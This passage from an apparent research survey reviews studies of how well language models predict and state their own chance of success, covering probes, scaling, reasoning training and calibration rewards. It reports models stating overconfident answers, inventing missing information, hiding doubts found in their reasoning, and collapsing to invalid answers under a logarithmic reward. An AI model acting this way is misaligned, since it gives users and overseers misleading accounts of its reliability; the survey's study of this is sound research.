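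| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 2025 | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| Logic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

The probes' ranking and calibration carried over between GSM8K and MATH. The logic probe ranked mathematics answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.81, but its calibration was much worse. The mathematics probes did poorly on logic, where even a probe trained on logic reached an AUROC of only 0.67.

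The paper's precision and recall figures imply that only about 12% of the intermediate answers on AIME 2025 were correct. Underconfidence can therefore account for at most 0.12 of the expected calibration error, and overconfidence must account for at least the remaining 0.13 to 0.19. AIME 2025 was both new to the probes and much harder, so difficulty alone could explain the overconfidence.

Probes don't always transfer between mathematics datasets either. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, a probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of only 0.55 on GSM8K.

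Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had written it. On MATH problems, the probe was right 65% of the time when the model was a tenth of the way through a section of its reasoning, compared with 79% at its best. But about 70% of the answers were correct, so always predicting success would have been more accurate than using the probe that early.

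Their most practical result suggests that models don't fully use the information they have about whether an answer is correct. When the researchers stopped R1-Distill-Llama-8B as soon as the probe gave an answer a 90% chance of being correct, its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88.6% and it wrote 19% less. The model had often kept checking answers that the probe could already identify from its activations as probably right.

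### Testing how the model reached its answer

Many patterns in a model's activations can correlate with success without contributing to it, and these correlations may disappear when the task changes. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether the model is still solving the task in the same way, mainly with a method called counterfactual simulation.

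Suppose a prompt lists two cities in Suriname with their country, then asks for the country of Lyon. The researchers know from earlier tests which part of the activations normally carries the country. They copy this part from the Lyon prompt into a prompt about another city, such as Kyoto, that the model has answered correctly. If the model answered "France" for Lyon and now answers "France" for Kyoto, its original answer probably came from the usual process. If it answered "Suriname" for Lyon but the copied activations produce "France", something else in the prompt, perhaps the examples, determined the original answer, and the method predicts an error.

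The researchers repeat the swap with $k$ different prompts and use the share of matches as the score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{answer after swap } i = \text{original answer}\bigr]$$

The experiments tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, each with two changes to the prompt that made the model less accurate. The table gives AUROC values for four of the ten changes. The ordinary probe reads the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, and the output-probability figures are the best of four versions.

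| Task and change | Ordinary probe, original prompts | Ordinary probe, changed prompts | Output probabilities, changed prompts | Counterfactual simulation, changed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a price range, new currency symbol | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Finding a name that isn't repeated, Chinese names | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| MMLU questions, added distracting option | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
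| Not revealing that a passage is from *Harry Potter*, longer passage | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

Replacing a currency symbol lowered the model's accuracy only from 96% to 91%, but it removed most of the ordinary probe's ability to predict errors. Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and it continued to work well as the changes became more disruptive. In the country task, accuracy was 89% with examples from Vietnam, and examples from Suriname reduced it to 72%. The AUROC of one measure based on output probabilities fell from 0.90 to 0.69, while counterfactual simulation's stayed at 0.93.

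The method can't yet replace an estimate made in advance, because it needs the model's answer for comparison. Huang and colleagues also tested value probing, which checks how clearly the activations encode an intermediate result and can be used before the model answers. It was less reliable, with an AUROC of 0.61 on the Chinese names.

Both methods require researchers to know how the model normally solves the task. The changes are also novel only in a limited sense, because Huang and colleagues defined them relative to the usual way of solving each task, not to the training data. A model has certainly seen other currency symbols before, for example. The results show that a signal can still work when the wording changes, but not that it would work on a task whose mechanism nobody has identified.

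### Several signals or one

These results may mean that models have separate signals for different kinds of task. Probes trained on GSM8K could predict success on that dataset even though probes trained on trivia couldn't. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also compared the directions they had found on small, specialised sets of questions. Most were nearly at right angles to each other, so they had almost nothing in common. The main exceptions were the directions for cities and notable people.

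The other reading is that a general signal exists but a probe trained on one task mixes it with cues that work only for that task. Directions at nearly right angles don't rule this out. Suppose each probe's direction is the sum of a general part $\mathbf{g}$ with length 1 and a task-specific part $\mathbf{s}_i$ with length 3, all at right angles to one another. The similarity between two probes, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, is then

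$$\cos(\mathbf{w}_1, \mathbf{w}_2) = \frac{1}{1 + 3^2} = 0.1$$

The probes look almost unrelated, although they share a signal. Averaging the directions from ten such tasks would cancel much of the task-specific part and raise the similarity to $\mathbf{g}$ from 0.32 to 0.73. This could explain why probes trained on TriviaQA, the most varied set, generally transferred best between factual sets.

The trivia probe worked on arithmetic and the logic probe could rank mathematics answers, which is evidence for a shared signal. But that signal could be output consistency rather than success, since the forecasters trained by Yax and colleagues tended to follow consistency on distant topics. There is also little evidence that more complex probes would find a general signal that simple ones miss, because the neural network's apparent advantage depended on two problems.

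The evidence best fits a partly shared signal for questions that a model answers in one step, and weaker, more task-specific signals for longer reasoning. A better test would train one probe on many kinds of task, train a second on a kind left out of the first probe's training, and compare how well the two rank tasks of that omitted kind. If they did equally well, the signal would be general. To test calibration as well, researchers would need to convert the first probe's scores to probabilities before seeing any results from the omitted kind.

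## Do larger models judge themselves better on unfamiliar tasks?

A larger language model can be better calibrated on average than a smaller one without judging itself any better on unfamiliar tasks. It may just solve more of the benchmark, which leaves fewer tasks on which it is far too confident. Most of the evidence fits this explanation, although in some model families the larger models are also slightly better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

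### Two ways to reach the same average

Suppose a model is overconfident by 0.02 on tasks within its competence and by 0.40 on tasks outside it. If a share $c$ of a benchmark lies within its competence, its average overconfidence is

$$0.02c + 0.40(1-c) = 0.40 - 0.38c$$

With half of the benchmark within a model's competence, the average is 0.21. If four fifths is within a larger model's competence, the average falls to 0.096, although nothing has changed on the tasks outside that competence.

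Another model could reach the same average without solving any more tasks, by being less overconfident about the ones it can't do:

| | Share within competence | Overconfidence within | Overconfidence outside | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Larger model with wider competence | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.096 |
| Larger model with better self-assessment | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.172 | 0.096 |

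The difference matters to anyone who gives the model a task outside its competence. On such tasks, the estimate is 40 points too high for the larger model with wider competence and 17 points too high for the one with better self-assessment. If a harder benchmark had only a fifth of its new tasks within either model's competence, average overconfidence would be 32 points for the first model and 14 for the second.

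Training can also make a model more confident but less overconfident without changing its size. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to imitate a copy of itself that could see extra information, such as an expert's demonstration. On science questions, the model's accuracy rose from 31% to 49%, and the confidence it stated after answering rose from 90% to 97%. Its overconfidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy, therefore fell from 59 to 48 percentage points.

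### More right answers and more wrong ones

The best-known warning about scale is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024). They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, the newest from 2023, on addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. They worded each task in 15 ways and sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

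Larger models and those trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers. But they also avoided far fewer questions, and wrong answers replaced much of the avoidance. In GPT-4, avoidance almost disappeared. Models also didn't reliably avoid harder questions more often. Where avoidance did correlate with difficulty, as it did for the last three GPT models on anagrams, cities and science, the correlation was weak. The city questions come closest to a test of familiarity, because Zhou and colleagues measured their difficulty by how little known the city was.

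The study also reports the share of a model's non-correct responses that were wrong answers rather than avoidance. With $i$ for incorrect and $a$ for avoidant responses, this is

$$\frac{i}{a+i}$$

Suppose an early model gives 30 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 50 avoidant responses, and a later one gives 60, 35 and 5. The share of non-correct responses that are wrong answers rises from 29% to 88%. This doesn't necessarily mean that self-knowledge has declined, because much of the early models' avoidance consisted of output that nobody could interpret as an answer. A model that responds to a sum with unrelated text hasn't recognised that the sum is too hard. Zhou and colleagues found that instruction-trained models more often avoided a question by saying they didn't know, but not consistently, and not often enough to offset the overall drop in avoidance.

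The GPT models differ in age and training as well as size. LLaMA and BLOOM allow a cleaner comparison, because nine of their pretrained models come both with and without instruction training. Instruction training made the models avoid fewer questions and give more wrong answers. Among models without it, those trained with more computation also gave considerably more wrong answers. So both scale and later training contributed to the increase in wrong answers, at least in models of that period.

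The study shows that models that solved more tasks were no more likely to decline the ones they couldn't solve. Like other tests of whether models decline tasks, it doesn't measure confidence.

### Declining in later models

Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples in which o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B still answered questions beyond their ability, but hand-picked examples can't show how often this happens. *AbstentionBench* (2025) more systematically tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, false premises and outdated information. It concludes that scale does little to help models learn when to abstain.

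*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 models on 6,000 questions from the factual test on which Claude Opus 5 guessed more often than Claude Opus 4.8. The paper's hallucination rate is almost the same as the share reported by Zhou and colleagues, except that it also counts partly correct answers as non-correct. The prompt told the models to answer only if they were confident, so wrong answers were harder to explain as the models following instructions.

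| | Correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 39% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | about 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% |

(The rate for Claude Opus 4.1 follows from its accuracy and its overall score of 4.8, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.)

Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, knew less than half as much as Claude Opus 4.1 but was much more likely to decline when it didn't know. GPT-5 and Grok 4 knew the same amount, but their rates differed by 17 points. Developers' training choices evidently matter a great deal, so comparing models from different companies is a poor way to find the effect of size. The questions are expert-level, and the test's makers used models' results to make sure the questions were hard enough, so the rates may be higher than on ordinary questions.

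### Several sizes from one family

Comparing models from the same family removes many of these differences. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, asking them to give their confidence with their answers. The set included Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters that had similar training. Among these, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models had lower calibration error and higher AUROC than the smaller ones, while the two smallest were often close to random guessing. The gains levelled off, and the 8-billion-parameter model was already competitive.

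A third measure, based on hedging words such as "probably", partly reversed the trend, with smaller models getting a higher AUROC. Tao and colleagues traced this to responses that ignored the instructions. The model used to assess hedging rated these responses as uncertain, and many of them were wrong, so the small models appeared to express uncertainty when they made errors.

The improvement in Qwen3's calibration could still come from wider competence. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) offers a way to check, because it reports results for each model size separately on an easier and a harder set of questions. The easier set, ARC-Challenge, contains school science questions, and the harder set, TruthfulQA, contains questions for which a popular misconception suggests a wrong answer. Eleven models from the Qwen2.5, Llama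 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, chose an option and stated their confidence in the same response. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5.

| | Accuracy, ARC | ECE, ARC | AUROC, ARC | Accuracy, TruthfulQA | ECE, TruthfulQA | AUROC, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 34% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 22% | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 1.5B | 67% | 0.21 | 0.49 | 43% | 0.41 | 0.50 |
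| 3B | 75% | 0.23 | 0.55 | 59% | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 7B | 88% | 0.04 | 0.58 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 14B | 92% | 0.02 | 0.66 | 79% | 0.13 | 0.63 |

On both sets, expected calibration error fell steeply as model size increased, but every model's median confidence stayed between 80% and 100%. Shen concludes that calibration improves with scale because accuracy rises towards a fixed level of confidence, not because confidence falls.

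The larger models also hardly adjusted their confidence on the harder questions. Between ARC and TruthfulQA, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy fell by 13 points and its calibration error rose by 11. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 16 points and its calibration error rose by the same amount. Excluding the smallest model in each family, the rise in calibration error was 80% to 101% of the fall in accuracy. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had the lowest percentage, but in the Llama family the larger model had the higher percentage, so adjustment did not consistently improve with size.

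Shen chose a confidence threshold on ARC to keep errors among accepted answers below 20%, then reused it on TruthfulQA. There, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model exceeded the limit by 10.8 percentage points and the 14-billion-parameter model by only 1.3. Both models' confidence passed the threshold on 99.8% of the questions, so their error rates were essentially those of the whole test, 31% and 21%. The larger model's lower error rate therefore came from answering more questions correctly, not from using confidence to reject wrong answers.

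The results are more favourable on AUROC. In the Qwen2.5 family it rose with size from about chance to 0.66 on ARC and 0.63 on TruthfulQA. A fixed level of confidence wouldn't produce this rise by itself, so the larger Qwen models' confidence scores carried some additional information about which answers were wrong, though not enough to lower their average confidence. The other families were less consistent. Gemma 3 12B reached 0.64 on TruthfulQA but only 0.51 on ARC, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed below 0.54 on both.

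### Larger and smaller models at similar accuracy

Shen's results also allow a rough comparison between a larger model on the harder set and a smaller model on the easier set, where the two are about equally accurate.

| Smaller model on ARC | Accuracy | ECE | Larger model on TruthfulQA | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67% | 0.21 | Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75% | 0.23 | Qwen2.5-14B | 79% | 0.13 |
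| Gemma 3 4B | 73% | 0.22 | Gemma 3 12B | 67% | 0.26 |

In the first pair, the larger model was nearly five times the size of the smaller one but had the same calibration error and almost the same accuracy. In the third, the larger model's error was 4 points higher, but its accuracy was also 5 or 6 points lower. The larger model was clearly better calibrated only in the second pair, since its error was 10 points lower and its accuracy only 3 or 4 points higher.

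Three pairs are too few to show whether larger models judge themselves better on unfamiliar tasks, especially since the two question sets differ. TruthfulQA's questions are designed to elicit common falsehoods, which could raise the larger models' confidence more than ordinary hard questions would. Both sets are also public and older than the models, so the comparison is about difficulty rather than novelty.

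### Families that don't fit

Calibration doesn't always improve when accuracy does, because confidence can change too. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) compared models of different sizes within the same families on questions about medical images. From 2 billion parameters to 7 or 8 billion, calibration error fell in 4 of 6 comparisons, but by only 0.002 on average. From 7 or 8 billion to 30 billion or more, it rose in 5 of 9 comparisons, and by 0.022 on average. Larger models tended to be more accurate, so their confidence in their answers probably rose as well.

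*Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) describes an exception in the other direction. The smaller models in the family it studied were severely overconfident when they stated their confidence, but the 70-billion-parameter model wasn't. We would expect this if a larger model had learned to express doubt. But whether the larger models did better depended on the measure. On a task that involves judging how two sentences are logically related, the smaller models had lower calibration errors than the larger ones but worse Brier scores.

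Larger models seem to judge themselves slightly better when a prompt is reworded, which is a mild form of novelty. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested how well confidence estimates hold up when the wording changes, comparing models only within the same family. The estimates improved slightly with size, but the trend was inconsistent across models and methods of measuring confidence.

### Tasks that no model can do

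No model, whatever its size, can do an impossible task, so testing models on such tasks removes the effect of larger models being able to do more. If larger models decline these tasks more often, they must be better at recognising them.

*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested this with programming requests. Some asked for code that theory shows to be impossible, and others involved nonexistent things with plausible names. The table gives the share of requests on which models made something up.

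| | Theoretically impossible | Plausible but nonexistent |
|---|---|---|
| Four models with up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% |
| Eight models with 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% |
| Five models with 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% |

Larger models did much better on the theoretical impossibilities. On the plausible inventions, the improvement was about half as large and not statistically significant (p = 0.059). When the request involved a nonexistent JavaScript or Rust package, even the largest models made something up 85% of the time.

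The contrast makes sense if the main advantage of larger models is broader knowledge. Textbooks cover theoretical limits, so a model can learn to recognise a request that violates one, and refusing is then a correct answer to a familiar question. A model can't learn a list of nonexistent packages in the same way, and nothing in the wording of a request identifies them, so it has to recognise that it has never encountered the name. The unknowable questions in ConfidenceBench, which stronger models handled cautiously, were also easy to recognise as unknowable.

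These results compare models from different companies, and they measure refusals rather than confidence. But *KGHaluBench* (2026) found a similar pattern for facts about people and things. It separates answers that get the subject wrong from those that get only the details wrong. Between models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and large commercial ones, errors about the subject fell from 55% to 12%, while errors of detail fell by only about 25%. About 40% of the stronger models' responses still contained a made-up fact. Larger models may therefore be less likely to mistake an unknown name for a known one, but may still name the wrong paper for a researcher they recognise.

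### Why rare material improves slowly

A theory of text generation suggests why scale might do less for rare material. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares a model's uncertainty while it generates text with its error in predicting text that people wrote. This is not self-assessment, but it is a form of calibration that doesn't depend on asking the model anything. If developers increase the amount of training data in proportion to model size $m$, the theory predicts

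$$\text{calibration error} \propto m^{\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1}$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how quickly frequency falls from common items to rare ones. If $\alpha = 2$, the exponent is −0.5, and a model 100 times as large has a tenth of the error. If $\alpha$ is about 1.11, rare items make up much more of the data, the exponent is −0.10, and cutting the error to a tenth would take 10 billion times as much data. The measured improvement in four model families was also very slow, although three of them have unpublished training details that might affect the result.

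Larger models may even be less aware of some mistakes. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured errors within long responses by comparing each model's token probabilities with those of a stronger model. The share of the squared error that a model's own uncertainty can't reveal grew from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion. Larger models began with better knowledge, but it deteriorated more over the course of a response. The measure treats the stronger model as the standard of truth, so that model's mistakes distort the result.

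### Size, generation or company

The other results on scale look contradictory until one asks which models they compare.

| | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues, confidence before coding | Only Claude models became less overconfident | Sizes and generations within companies |
| Suvarna and colleagues, confidence before command-line tasks | GLM-5.2 was less overconfident than two 9B models | Sizes and companies |
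| Kadavath and colleagues, trained confidence before answering | Larger models generally carried it over better to other tasks | Sizes within one family |
| Humanity's Last Exam, confidence after answering | Calibration error fell, largely because accuracy rose | Generations and companies |

The study by Kadavath and colleagues is the strongest evidence that size itself improves self-assessment on unfamiliar tasks, although it tested a trained classifier rather than stated confidence. The fall in error on Humanity's Last Exam is the weakest evidence for an effect of size, because the models also differ in how they were trained.

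The evidence suggests that larger models' stated confidence looks better mainly because they are competent at more tasks. Shen's results support this most directly, since confidence barely changed while accuracy more than doubled in all three families. Size also seems to improve discrimination in some families, which could help a user choose between tasks. Neither finding shows that larger models can accurately estimate their chance of success on a new task.

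### A comparison at a fixed success rate

To decide the question, researchers would need to compare overconfidence at the same success rate, across sizes of one family, on new tasks. For a model of size $N$ that solves each task in a group with probability $s$, they would calculate

$$O_N(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid s, N, \text{novel}\,] - s$$

where $p$ is the confidence stated before any attempt. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model each receive new tasks that they solve 30% of the time. If both state 70%, both are overconfident by 40 points, and any difference in their averages on a whole benchmark comes from competence. If the larger one states 50%, its overconfidence is only 20 points, and its self-assessment has improved.

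A larger and a smaller model would need different tasks to have the same chance of success, because the larger one solves most of what the smaller one finds moderately hard. The larger model's tasks might look harder, which could lower its confidence even if it were no better at judging its own ability. Researchers could check for this by asking the smaller model about the larger one's tasks. If its confidence fell just as much, the appearance of the tasks would explain the difference. Another solution is to use questions like the life-expectancy ones in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, where changing the permitted error gives models of different sizes the same chance of success on the same subject.

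An easier first test could use invented software packages. Researchers would ask models of each size in a family how likely they are to write a working program with a named package. The list would mix invented names with obscure real ones so that a model couldn't do well by always answering 0%. The success rate for the invented packages is zero at every model size, so researchers wouldn't need to run any programs to measure it.

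## Does reasoning training improve self-assessment on new problems?

After working on a question, reasoning models usually state better-calibrated confidence than ordinary models. It's much less clear that they are better at predicting success in advance, because a reasoning model may solve the problem while thinking about its chances.

### Asking before the reasoning starts

To measure a reasoning model's confidence in advance, researchers have to keep it from working out a solution first. Telling the model not to solve the problem, as Kale did, may not be enough, because the model can ignore the instruction. Barkan and colleagues used a stronger control, a reasoning budget of zero. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025), a study of how to decide whether a question needs long reasoning, measures confidence before any real reasoning by filling in the model's reasoning section with a statement that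 the model has finished thinking. Finlay and colleagues trained models to write one estimate at the start of the response, before their working, and another after the answer.

A model that estimates its ability with a zero reasoning budget may misjudge how well it will do if it later attempts the task with reasoning switched on. GPT-OSS-20B solved 40% of the AIME 2025 problems at low reasoning effort and 93% at high effort, so an estimate of 40% would be accurate at low effort but 53 points too low at high effort. The researcher has to tell the model which conditions to predict for.

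Long tasks partly avoid the difficulty because a model can't run a program's tests in its hidden reasoning. Reasoning models judged their progress on the software issues in SWE-bench Verified no better than non-reasoning models did.

### Better confidence after slow thinking

The best evidence in favour of reasoning models comes from Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same four base models, each with about 32 billion parameters. They used two factual question sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, and the mathematical and other parts of two harder multiple-choice sets, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. Every model received the same instructions to reason about the question, then reason about its confidence, and then choose one of ten confidence levels, so all of these estimates were made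 after the attempt.

In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC. The table shows three of the pairs on the factual sets, with the reasoning model second in each.

| | Accuracy, TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, NonambigQA | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 72% | 0.13 | 0.77 | 52% | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 73% | 0.04 | 0.78 | 49% | 0.20 | 0.75 |
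| GLM-4 | 81% | 0.08 | 0.68 | 64% | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| GLM-Z1 | 82% | 0.03 | 0.78 | 57% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct | 72% | 0.13 | 0.75 | 51% | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| EXAONE-Deep | 69% | 0.10 | 0.76 | 45% | 0.29 | 0.74 |

Higher accuracy can't explain these gains, because on NonambigQA all three reasoning models answered fewer questions correctly than their counterparts but were still better calibrated. The reasoning models also used more of the confidence scale. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-Instruct gave more than 80% of its answers one of the two confidence levels centred on 85% and 95%, while R1-Distill-Qwen varied its confidence more, though it rarely went below 55%.

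Yoon and colleagues looked for the source of the improvement by stopping the models after each tenth of their reasoning and asking for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as they worked, while the ordinary models' calibration did not improve consistently and sometimes got worse.

The researchers then used GPT-4.1 to edit R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning, removing the places where the model backtracked or considered alternatives and leaving only the steps that supported the final answer. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen the edited version and had it state its confidence again.

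| | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full working | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Without backtracking or alternatives | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| No working | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

Without the backtracking, the model was about as badly calibrated as it was with no working at all, although its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones better. Removing only the model's discussion of its confidence made much less difference. The model apparently based its confidence on how the attempt had gone, which it couldn't know beforehand, so a rejected alternative or a failed check lowered it.

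Reasoning training wasn't necessary to improve calibration. When Yoon and colleagues showed GLM-4 three examples of slow thinking, its expected calibration error (ECE) on NonambigQA fell from 0.34 to 0.13. But making the reasoning models think longer by adding the word "Wait" to their working didn't reliably improve their calibration further.

### Confident answers to hard questions

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reach a less favourable conclusion in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini to answer questions from five public benchmarks and state their confidence. The models were typically overconfident, often stating more than 85% confidence even when wrong.

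Calibration was good on ARC-Challenge (2018) and MMLU (2020), but poor on StrategyQA (2021), GPQA (2023) and SimpleQA (2024). The models were also less accurate on the newer sets, so the poorer calibration may not be an effect of novelty. Across the five benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was close to −1 for three of the models and −0.69 for Claude. A model that states nearly the same high confidence on every benchmark would produce a correlation of about −1, regardless of the age of the questions.

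Mei and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning for Claude and o3-mini. They write in their abstract that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident, but calibration improved on average across the benchmarks. On GPQA, high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5% compared with low effort. On SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose by more than accuracy did. The reason may be that extra reasoning can't supply a missing fact but can make an answer seem better supported.

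On questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. This is weaker evidence of growing overconfidence than it appears, because ECE equals mean confidence when every answer is wrong, and even a calibrated model's confidence can rise on the questions it still fails. Suppose a model solves 50% of a test at low effort, with 50% confidence on every question, then solves 70% at high effort, with 70% confidence on every question. It is calibrated both times, but its confidence on the questions it still fails has risen by 20 points.

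Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to find flaws and reassess the answer. This made DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini better calibrated, but it made Claude more overconfident.

### Questions that nobody can answer

*AbstentionBench* tests whether models recognise that a question has no definite answer. Some of its questions are school and university problems that lack information needed to solve them. They look like familiar exercises, but the correct response is to point out what is missing.

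The study compared two models fine-tuned for reasoning, a version of Llama 3.3 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they came from. Reasoning training made the models abstain on unanswerable questions 24% less often on average. The decline appeared even in mathematics and science, where the training had raised accuracy on answerable questions. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and then solved the resulting problem.

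Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens increased its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. The researchers also tested versions of the Tülu 3 models released after each stage of training. Abstention fell after the reinforcement learning stage that rewarded verifiably correct responses.

The models' reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally detected that a problem was unsolvable but left this out of their answers. Instructing models when to abstain improved results in *AbstentionBench*, so some failures came from how the models chose to respond rather than from a complete lack of relevant information.

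### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies make different comparisons. Mei and colleagues did not test models without reasoning training, so their results show that reasoning models are overconfident but not whether the training caused it. A reasoning model can be overconfident and still be better calibrated than its non-reasoning counterpart.

The way researchers measure confidence explains more of the difference in results. Yoon and colleagues and *AbstentionBench* each compared a related reasoning model with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The reasoning model in Yoon and colleagues' study stated better-calibrated confidence when asked, while the one in *AbstentionBench* declined fewer unanswerable questions when not asked for its confidence. These results are compatible, because a model may assign an answer a 55% chance of being correct and still give it without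 mentioning the doubt.

Results can also differ when confidence is computed from output probabilities. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning raised the probability that vision-language models assigned to their answers. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length doesn't explain the increase. A more likely explanation is that the reasoning often already contains the answer, which makes that answer easy to predict at the end.

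*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes that reasoning could make a model overconfident because everything it writes after its first guess depends on that guess and tends to agree with it. The model's confidence then grows even if the guess was wrong. Backtracking would interrupt this process, which could explain why removing it from R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning did so much damage.

Both kinds of model are less well calibrated on harder questions. The three ordinary models in the table were less accurate on NonambigQA than on the easier TriviaQA, and their calibration error rose by 84% to 93% of the drop in accuracy. For the reasoning models, the figure was 65% to 78%, so they seem to have adjusted their confidence more for the harder questions, but still not nearly enough. On LifeEval's life-expectancy questions, where reasoning can't reveal the outcome, reasoning models' confidence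 correlated at 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

None of these studies isolates the effect of familiarity. The benchmarks used by Yoon and Mei are public, and neither team compared familiar and novel questions that a model solves equally often. The incomplete problems in *AbstentionBench* come closest to such a test, and the results suggest that reasoning training can make a model more likely to apply a familiar procedure where it doesn't work.

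### A reward with no place for doubt

Reasoning training commonly gives a model one point for a correct final answer and nothing for a wrong one. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $q$, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p$$

Since the reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence $q$, a model that always states 99% earns as much as one that states its true chance of success. This neither directly favours overconfidence in the stated number nor corrects it. Like tests graded this way, the reward also encourages guessing.

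Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty based on the Brier score. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, their reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

A correct answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong answer with full confidence loses 1. A wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

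The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so the expected score is highest when the model's stated confidence equals its true probability of being right. The expected score is then $p^2$, so it is also higher when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected score is 0.36 at a stated confidence of 60% but only 0.20 at 100%.

Both parts of the reward matter. When Damani and colleagues rewarded only calibration and applied this reward to the whole response, accuracy fell to zero, because a worthless answer with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. A logarithmic penalty can cause the same problem even alongside a reward for correctness. For an answer with a 20% chance of being right, the expected reward is

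$$0.2 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.8\ln 0.8 \approx -0.30$$

A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0, which is better. In a small test of predicting the next draw from five options, training with the logarithmic penalty led the model to give an invalid answer almost every time. With the Brier penalty, it was right 34% of the time. Training with the logarithmic penalty didn't cause this collapse into invalid answers on ordinary factual questions.

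The proof shows which behaviour receives the highest reward, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce that behaviour. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that changes that improve accuracy can conflict with those that improve calibration. Their method separates the two objectives, so the calibration reward affects only the part of the response that states confidence.

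### From trained questions to other questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model had reason to be uncertain. They separately trained it on mathematics, then tested each version on several other public datasets. In every case, the model stated its confidence after answering.

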